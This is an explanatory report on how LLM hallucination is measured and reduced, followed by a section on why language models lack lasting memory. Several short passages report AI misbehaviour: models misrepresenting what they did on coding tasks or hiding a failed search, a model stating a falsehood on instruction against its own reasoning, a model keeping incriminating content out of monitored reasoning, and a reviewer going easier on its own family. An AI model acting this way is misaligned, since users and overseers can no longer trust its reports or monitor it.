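The simplest tests ask short questions with one right answer. OpenAI released a widely used one, SimpleQA, in late 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it has 4,326 questions on subjects from history to television, hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which gives two error rates. One is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which is the chance that a user who asks such a question gets a false answer. The other is the share of attempted questions that it answers wrongly, which is the chance that any answer it gives is false.

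*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) identifies wrong reference answers in the original SimpleQA and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Such mistakes matter more as models improve, because if 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would still appear to err 3% of the time. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that had interested many users and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so a model's training data probably included each fact. It keeps only the questions that were hard for models, so a 50% error rate does not mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are wrong.

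To measure errors about a source, a tester gives the model a document and compares its output with it. The error rate may be the share of summaries that contain any unsupported claim, or the share of all claims that are unsupported. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a score instead of either rate. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests published with the new models, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model. One of the audit's scores, on a scale up to 10, covers how often or how badly the model misrepresents files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages.

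Long answers can contain dozens of claims, so graders split them up and check the claims one by one. The error rate per claim then comes out much lower than the share of answers with an error somewhere in them. Aigazine, a news site, reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
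| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If errors were independent, a rate of 0.8% per claim would put at least one error in 5.8% of answers with about seven claims each. If the answers contained more claims than that, either the errors clustered in a few answers or many were too small to count as major. The site reports an improvement of roughly 30 to 40 percent, which matches the 34% fall in responses with major errors since GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, and the fall since GPT-5 is only 21%. An AI model with web access graded the responses, so its mistakes also affect these figures.

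Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools, and its instructions say to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions,

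index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula leaves out every question the model got right. A hallucination rate of 80% therefore means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 80% and a partial answer or an admission of ignorance to the rest. It doesn't mean that 80% of all the model's answers are false. The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for a threshold of t = 0.5 in the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues.

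### Nearly equal accuracy, a third of the errors

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. They reported the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the other rows in the table below follow from those three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 24% | 22% |
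| Abstained, out of all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −51 | −4 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini two points ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini. Over 1,000 questions, though, GPT-5-thinking-mini gives 490 fewer false answers and only 20 fewer right ones. Its error rate is about two thirds lower per question, but less than a third lower per attempted answer, because it attempts fewer questions.

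The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, is selective about when it abstains. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it attempted only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right, down from 24%, and about 36% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole gap, but the newer model evidently has some information about which of its answers are doubtful.

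When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered a question instead of declining, it was still wrong more than half the time. Under a scoring rule that deducts one point per error, it would have scored higher by declining every question. With the three-point penalty that goes with a confidence threshold of 0.75, it would score −56 per 100 questions.

### When newer models hallucinated more

Newer models have not always hallucinated less. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their system card, whose results table is reproduced in Willison (2025), reports hallucination rates on PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people. The rate was 16% for the earlier model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Yet o3 was also the most accurate of the three, at 59%, compared with 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini.

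The card defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. If that means a share of all questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucination on 37% of them, and o3 on only 8%. On this reading, o3 answered 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. When o3 did answer, it was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 25% for o1 and 57% for o4-mini, so more guessing explains only part of the reversal.

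Willison found the rise interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had, as far as he could tell, shared no further details of the test. The year before, OpenAI had found that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and suggested that they might use their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. The PersonQA result counts against this idea. If o3 declined as rarely as the figures imply, reasoning before answering does not by itself make a model cautious.

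### What the models of 2026 score

In the first AA-Omniscience results, from November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for refusing every question. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By spring 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 33, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a later edition of the leaderboard with 44.

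All these scores come from the first version of the test, so they can be roughly compared, although Jackson and colleagues designed the question set so that they could keep updating it. The next table breaks down five results per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis published each model's accuracy and either its index or its hallucination rate. The remaining entries are calculated from the formulas, and rounding may put the derived rates off by up to about four points.

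| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73% |

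From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100 questions, even though the hallucination rate rose. Wrong answers fell because GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, not because it declined to answer more often. When it lacked the correct answer, it nearly always guessed.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 28% in Artificial Analysis's (2025) announcement and 26% in Jackson and colleagues' paper. It still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Among answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's. A user therefore has about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model, even though their published hallucination rates are 26% and 81%. The difference is that Haiku gives such answers less than half as often as GPT-5. On the September board, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest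 hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, however little it knows.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the first version of *AA-Omniscience* with v1.1. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, and its scores can't be added to the table above. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

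Carbon and Fable 5.1 earned their top scores in different ways. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% together imply that it answers about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and about 5 wrongly. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, but answers about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Carbon does modestly better if each wrong answer loses one point. If each lost three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These figures describe Fable 5.1's behaviour under the test's own instructions, and it might answer fewer questions if told of the higher penalty. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%, but it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, since it is not among the top three.

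Anthropic ran the public part of AA-Omniscience on Claude Mythos 5.1 and reports a net score of 0.57. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. If the score is a proportion, it would be 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, well above the 43 that Fable 5.1 received in September. Using only public questions probably explains little of the gap, because Artificial Analysis finds that public and private scores differ by only 0.2 points on average in version 1.1. Fable's safeguards may explain some of it, since they send certain questions on subjects such as biology and computer security to a less capable model.

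Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. In the automated audit, however, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models did. Honesty under pressure also got worse. On the MASK benchmark, the model would write that the moon landing was faked when a developer's instructions called for it, although its written reasoning identified the claim as false.

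OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an older model. OpenAI measured whether the new model's response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that the rates do not describe ordinary use. The selection also favours newer models, because a model that makes just as many mistakes as its predecessors, but different ones, will score better on conversations chosen for the predecessors' errors.

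### Training models to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain by asking it each question several times, comparing its answers with known facts, and rewarding "I don't know" over a wrong answer on questions it usually gets wrong. The model has to learn to link some internal sign of uncertainty to declining. If it learned only that declining is safe, it would refuse questions it could have answered.

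As an indication of the possible gain, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, and two fewer right ones. However, it gave no answer to 52 questions in 100. A researcher who can look things up loses little by this and is less likely to be misled, but a customer-service bot that declined half of all enquiries would be of little use.

A model does not need to be very capable to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that good calibration takes much less computing power than accuracy. They give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from partial knowledge, which commercial models have of nearly every subject.

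A lower error rate lasts only if developers keep training for it. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, which would have counted as progress if Anthropic had looked only at accuracy.

### Searching before answering

With web search or other forms of RAG, a model can look up a fact instead of recalling it. It must identify when it needs to do so, write a query, choose among the results that the software places in its context window, and report their contents correctly.

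Kalai and colleagues remark that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, while the two models they compare got less than a quarter of the questions right. Search is the likely reason for the difference, since SimpleQA's makers wrote questions with settled, checkable answers. Search helps much less with questions that have no published answer or on which published sources disagree.

Each step also adds a chance of failure. Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it cannot answer from memory. If it searches for 90 of them, finds a suitable page for 90% of those, and reads 95% of those pages correctly, it answers about 77 questions correctly. On the other 23, it guesses, abstains or misreports a real page. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a system with a good search engine and a careful reader can still fail to answer more than a fifth of such questions correctly.

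A model's existing knowledge affects how well it searches. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand the context and abbreviations in a request to search for the right thing. A badly calibrated model may search unnecessarily, which wastes time and money, and fail to search when it should. They suggest that cautious models with modest knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with tools, because they can pass questions they are unsure about to a tool.

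A more serious failure occurs when the search breaks down and the model answers anyway. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users have more reason to trust an answer they believe came from a search, so an undisclosed search failure may do more harm than an ordinary guess.

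### Checking with tools or a second model

A program can catch some errors without subject expertise. Running code shows whether it works, a database shows whether a court case exists, and a log of the model's actions shows whether it ran the tests it claims to have run. OpenAI checked models' claims about their own actions on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, and found that Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. These checks are strict and take few resources to run, but they cover only what someone has made checkable. A database can confirm that a case exists without showing that the judge held what the model claims.

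For everything else, developers can have a second model review the answer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. The reviewer catches 80 of the false ones and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. The system then delivers 875 answers, of which 20 are false, so the error rate among delivered answers falls from 10% to 2.3%. However, 45 correct answers are lost, and every question requires a second computation.

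That calculation assumes the reviewer can recognise any of the errors, but models trained on similar text are likely to share misconceptions. If the reviewer shared the misconceptions behind half of the 100 false answers and caught 80% of the rest, 60 would get through, and 6.6% of delivered answers would be wrong. A reviewer that searches the web or consults the source document should do better than one that relies on its memory, because it has information the first model lacked.

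Models used as reviewers may also favour output from their own family. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade records of bad behaviour, such as misleading output, it graded them about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently if it was told that another instance of Claude had produced them. The effect is small and concerns conduct rather than factual accuracy, but it is one reason for a developer to use a reviewer from a different family.

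Benchmarks also depend on second models. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. But a grader has an easier job than a reviewer because it is given the correct answer. Its agreement with human graders therefore does not show how well it would catch errors without that answer.

### Signals from inside the model

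A detector can also look for signs of doubt in the way the model produces an answer. One sign is a low probability for crucial tokens, such as the digits of a date. Another is inconsistency, which software can detect by asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the replies. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. A third method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that pass between the model's layers while the model writes statements known to be true or false.

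Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but it needs labelled examples from the kind of work it will monitor and access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial models usually lack.

GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstentions give indirect evidence of how much a model's own uncertainty can help reduce hallucination. It was right 46% of the time when it answered, almost double the 24% for o4-mini, which answered nearly every question. A good detector might separate true from false answers better than the model's own abstentions do. But all of these methods rely on signs of uncertainty, so they can miss errors the model makes with confidence. If the training text repeated a false date more often than the true one, the model will assign the false date a high probability and give it every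 time, so neither its token probabilities nor its consistency will reveal the error.

A model's written reasoning is another signal, and the easiest for people to read. Anthropic could tell that Mythos 5.1 had the correct information about the moon landing because the model wrote that the landing was real before it gave the false answer. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, which suggests that this signal may become less reliable. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it applies more to deliberate deception than to honest mistakes.

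### Law and medicine

Hallucination rates on general questions are a poor guide to professional work, where one false statement can outweigh many true ones. Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in their six fields came from three developers, so the best model overall may not be the best for law or health.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* announcement reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in internal tests on high-stakes prompts about areas such as medicine, law and finance. This relative reduction does not show how many errors remain. If 2% of the older model's claims were false, for example, the newer model's rate would be 0.95%. In a memo of 30 claims with independent errors, the chance of at least one false claim would then fall from 45% to 25%, so a lawyer would still have to check every memo.

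A test of legal work by Artificial Analysis scores each document as a whole. It uses 120 unpublished tasks in 24 practice areas from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Three judges grade each piece of work criterion by criterion, and the current version of the test also compares the work with the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit, which is close to how a court would treat a brief with one invented precedent. The score is a strict measure of usable work, but it does not isolate hallucination, because a model can fail a task by inventing a clause or by overlooking one.

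In medicine, OpenAI uses HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Longer answers satisfy more criteria, so both scores include a deduction of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score by about 3.5 points from 68.2.

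The correction also matters for hallucination, since each added sentence could contain an error. But HealthBench measures an answer's overall quality, so a higher score doesn't show that false statements became rarer. An answer might gain points for asking about a patient's other medicines and still give the wrong dose. The scores also depend on how OpenAI runs the test. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after publishing Astra's results, the company revised them because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

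## Why do language models lack lasting memory, and is the limit built in?

A deployed language model forgets a conversation because ordinary use doesn't change its weights. Developers can work around this by lengthening the context window, training the weights further, or storing information outside the model. Theorems set some limits on context windows and external stores, but none shows that a system built around a language model can't have lasting memory. The main obstacles are cost and the lack of a reliable training method.

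### From one message to the end of the session

Suppose a user tells the accountant's assistant to send Ms Aydin's reports in euros. Software splits the message into about a dozen tokens. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors, for every token. The key works like a label, the value holds what later tokens can take from this one, and the query is what the token compares with the labels of the tokens before it. This mechanism is called attention. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

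weight = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(qᵢ · k) over all tokens so far

and the model adds up the values in proportion to these weights. When it reaches a sum of money in Ms Aydin's report, the query at that point matches the keys of the earlier instruction, whose values raise the probability of a euro sign.

The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The software discards this cache after the session, and the next session starts without any instruction given in the earlier one.

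Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. One copy serves many customers at once, so an update based on Ms Aydin's file would alter everyone else's answers and might reveal her data. However, fixed weights also leave the model's knowledge to become outdated. Mohsin and colleagues cite research in which more than half of time-dependent facts went out of date within months.

### What a year in the context window would cost

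The most direct remedy is never to end the session. Its cost follows from a model's published design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's 70-billion-parameter model 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, a head being one of several attention computations that run side by side. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the head dimension of the 3.1 version as 128. With a key and a value for each head, and 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

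80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

A full window of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 42 GB. If an assistant handles 50,000 tokens a day for one user, it will process 12.5 million tokens in a working year of 250 days. The cache for those tokens would take up about 4.1 TB, which is 29 times the size of the model's weights. The Llama paper reports 3.94 characters per token for English, so the year's text would fit in about 49 MB, and the cache would be some 83,000 times as large as the text.

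Generation is also slower, because the hardware must read the whole cache to produce each new token. A machine that read 4 TB per second would need about a second per token, or about eight minutes for a 500-token letter.

Engineers have already reduced the memory needed. In each layer of Llama 3, 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, the year would take 33 TB instead of 4.1 TB. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the 4.1 TB to about 1 TB. Both methods reduce memory by a constant factor, so the memory needed still doubles when the history doubles.

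### How far the cache can shrink

To stop the growth, software has to throw something away. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) reviews the usual methods. A sliding window keeps only the most recent tokens. Another method also keeps the first few tokens, which tend to attract a lot of attention throughout, and a third keeps whichever tokens have received the most attention so far. All of them rely on a guess about which tokens will matter later. If the user mentioned euros only once, in March, that detail may well be gone by the time Ms Aydin's next report is due in October.

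Haris and Onak prove that no method can win this bet on every possible input. Any algorithm that reliably approximates attention over n tokens, with keys and values of dimension d, needs memory that grows in proportion to n × d, provided that d is at least proportional to the logarithm of n. The proof turns attention into a way of sending messages:

- Alice has a table of bits with n rows and d columns. Bob wants to know one bit, but Alice doesn't know which. A classic theorem shows that if she may send only one message, its length must be proportional to the size of the whole table.
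- Alice feeds the table to the attention algorithm. Each row becomes the value of one token, and the tokens' keys point in almost perpendicular directions. She then sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
- Bob enters a query that points along the key of the row he wants, scaled up until nearly all the attention falls on that row. The output is close to the row, and he reads off his bit.

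If the algorithm had squeezed the table into much less space, Alice's message would have been shorter than the classic theorem allows.

The result covers every compression method, but it limits only how slowly memory can grow and leaves the number of bytes open. If the constant in the bound were 1, and each of Llama's 640 key-value heads needed its own share, the working year would require 128 GB, 1/32 of the full cache. The proof also depends on a table that could contain anything, whereas a year of accounts is full of repetition. Haris and Onak conclude that compression should exploit such structure, though they also show that having attention fall on only a few tokens isn't enough if those tokens follow no pattern. General-purpose methods have little room left to improve. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) brings the upper and lower bounds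 on memory close together, including how the requirement grows with the precision of the approximation.

Software can also get around the theorem by keeping the 49 MB of text and recomputing keys and values for the parts it needs. Storage is then no longer the problem, but the software has to find the right parts.

A state-space model such as Mamba compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size block of numbers, which it updates at every token, rather than keeping a growing list of keys and values. Processing the millionth token therefore takes no more computation than the tenth, but the compression can lose information. The same counting argument applies as for facts stored in the weights, since a state of 5 million bits can't hold the answers to 10 million unrelated yes-or-no questions. The model has to discard some information before the questions arrive. It may lose an invoice number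 it read in March, for example, because nothing at that point indicates that a client will ask about it in October.

A single working year of text, though, is far below the counting limit. A state as large as Llama's cache for 1,000 tokens would take up 328 MB, more than six times the size of the year's raw text. The counting argument doesn't establish whether training can teach a model to pack text that densely and still find things in it.

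### Why models use less than the window they have

A model may not use its whole context window effectively, even when the window fits in memory. Engineers call the decline in a model's use of information as its context grows "context rot". Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that Llama 3.1 70B, trained for a context of 128,000 tokens, made effective use of only about 64,000. They trace context rot to three causes and offer a lemma for each, but the lemmas are too weak to support their conclusion that the shortfall is mathematically necessary.

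Their first cause is too little training at long distances. In SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, fewer than 20% of the training pairs in a 2,048-token window lay more than half a window apart. This is partly geometry, because even if every document filled the window, only a quarter of all token pairs would be that far apart. According to the lemma, attention between positions that rarely occur together in training stays close to its untrained starting point. But the proof leaves out the training signal from all other pairs of positions. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses the same weights at every position, so training at short range also changes long-range attention and may improve or worsen it.

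The second cause is how models represent position. In the original transformer, each position has a code made of waves of different frequencies, and the match between two codes weakens as the positions get farther apart. The lemma covers only the positional part of the match. According to the paper, a strong match in content can make up for a weak positional one, and developers can stretch the waves to suit a longer window.

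The third cause, which the paper calls softmax crowding, comes straight from the attention formula. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token in the window. Its share of the attention still shrinks as the window fills up:

| Tokens in the window | Attention on the relevant token, with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 |
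| 128,000 | 15% | 11.8 |
| 12.5 million | 0.2% | 16.3 |

As the lemma shows, any fixed lead in attention score eventually becomes too small as the window grows. But the lead the model needs grows only with the logarithm of the window, so going from 128,000 tokens to a whole working year adds less than 5 points. Attention can produce such a lead in principle. The proof by Haris and Onak does this by scaling Bob's query in proportion to the logarithm of n. The model has to learn to do this in training, and real text makes that harder because irrelevant passages often resemble the relevant one.

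All three lemmas therefore describe what happens if training or design stays as it is. Mohsin and colleagues list remedies for each cause, including training more on long-range pairs, rescaling position codes and restricting attention to the best-matching tokens.

### Training the weights on new experience

The second way to keep a fact is to train the model on it. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They trained a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

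Training a network on a new fact can damage an old one even when the network has room for both, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a network answers a question (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It correctly answers 2 to an old question, (1, 1), and must now learn to answer 3 to a new one, (1, 0). Training on the new question alone changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one has become 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both, but training missed them because it did not penalise errors on the old question.

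Language models show this forgetting too, but the amount varies widely between experiments. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects many of them. In one, further training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by roughly 10%, and larger models forgot more. Another method of post-training led to a loss of about 2%. A comparison of several models found that some got much worse while others hardly changed. Losses can also be uneven within one model. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports that subject knowledge improved over a series of training tasks while reasoning and reading comprehension declined.

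A model can score worse on a test while its weights still hold the ability being tested. One study in the 2025 collection attributes much of the loss to a change in how the model infers which task it faces, with the underlying ability still intact. Another attributes it mainly to weaker instruction-following. Such losses should be easier to reverse than the loss of knowledge that training has overwritten.

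The most dependable remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the toy network, training on both questions gives the weights 3 and −1. According to *MSSR* (2026), the alternatives are hard to apply at the scale of language models. Protecting important weights requires reliably estimating which of several billion weights matter, using the old model as a teacher adds training and storage, and giving each task its own parts of the network complicates deployment. But replay needs old examples, and people who adapt a model often have no access to its original training data.

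Several newer methods try to do without that data. In *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025) allow changes only in directions that don't affect old behaviour. In the toy network, the old answer stays the same if w₂ falls by as much as w₁ rises, and following that rule leads to 3 and −1 without using the old question again. In a large model, the directions that need protection drift during training. Zhang and colleagues identify this drift as a key reason why earlier methods failed over long series of tasks, and their method tracks it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) instead undo some of the changes after training, choosing each partly by its size relative to the original weight. They report forgetting of 0.25%, with 99.67% of the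 accuracy on the new tasks preserved.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to a model's last layer, which uses a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary to calculate that token's probability. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, forgetting was concentrated in the lists for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. This is partly because Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's training signal, so even a faint signal can produce a full-sized step. A constant in the divisor, called epsilon, damps such steps. Raising it only in the last layer removed between 39% and 68% of forgetting in seven stable set-ups, and nearly 80% in one that also used replay. Correcting the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to act during training.

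None of this work proves that a network must forget when it learns. A network of fixed size does eventually run out of room, and the toy network has no spare direction for a third fact, but a model with 70 billion weights is far from that limit when it learns one client's preferences. Developers lack a method they can trust through thousands of small updates, since most of these experiments cover one round of training or a short series. Storing a separate copy of a 70-billion-weight model for each of a million users would also take 140 petabytes, so personal updates would probably have to be kept in small sets of added weights.

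### Finding the right note

An external store avoids both problems, because a year of text fits on any phone and adding a note doesn't change the model's weights. The hard part is finding the right note later. If the software files a preference under the client's name, an ordinary database lookup can find it. When a request doesn't specify which note to look up, most systems use embeddings. A neural network converts each note and the request into vectors, and the software returns the k notes whose vectors best match the request's.

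Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that a vector of fixed length can't support every possible set of results. They require each relevant note to outscore each irrelevant one by a gap of at least 2γ, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two requests with different correct results must then have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the request vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

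number of possible sets of k notes out of n ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. With γ = 0.1, the minimum number of dimensions is as follows.

| Notes in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem rules out only very demanding uses, such as returning any set of 1,000 notes from a store of a billion. An assistant that looks for two or ten notes is far below that limit. The size of the gap between the scores of the wanted notes and the rest also matters. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k notes if the gap can be arbitrarily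 small, so five dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair. But for a million notes, the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁵, which rounding error would wipe out.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions such as who likes a certain food. Exactly two descriptions answer each question, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the people. The best embedding models found less than 20% of the right descriptions, even when they could return 100 results per question. When the test included only those 46 descriptions, the models still couldn't find all the answers within 20 results.

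A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain this failure. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, while the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also points out that Weller and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that LIMIT needs long vectors. Weller and colleagues extrapolated from the same kind of direct adjustment that 1,024 dimensions would stop covering all pairs at about 4 million documents. But Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible gap grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, so the extrapolated curve can't be the geometric limit. They also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

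Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes and found that suitable request vectors usually exist, but the networks haven't learned to produce them. The researchers froze the document vectors and computed the best request vector they could find for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, while the networks that actually convert questions into vectors rarely reached 50%. After training on LIMIT, a network with 2,560 dimensions answered the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right descriptions for new questions, although all those descriptions had appeared in training.

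Wikum and colleagues also prove that such learning can be infeasible even when a small network could perform the task perfectly. They construct a task that a broad class of training methods, those that use only averages over the data, can't learn in any feasible number of steps. In this task, changing one word of a query can completely change the set of correct documents. Ordinary requests are seldom like that, so the theorem doesn't show that this barrier causes the poor results on real datasets.

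Other methods of retrieval do much better on LIMIT, and each has a price:

- *Word search.* BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts matching words and gives rare ones more weight, came close to a perfect score. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version with synonyms, its score fell by 89%, against 39% for one of the embedding models.
- *Several vectors per document.* A multi-vector model keeps a vector for each token, finds the best match in the document for every token of the request, and adds up the scores. After training, one such model found 99.8% of the right descriptions for new questions in the test by Wikum and colleagues. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) backs this up with theory. The index is larger, since a note of 200 tokens needs up to 200 vectors.
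- *Reading the candidates.* Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once, got every answer right. Reading a whole working year for each request would fill Llama's window 98 times, so developers use a cheaper search to pick candidates first, and whatever that search misses stays lost.

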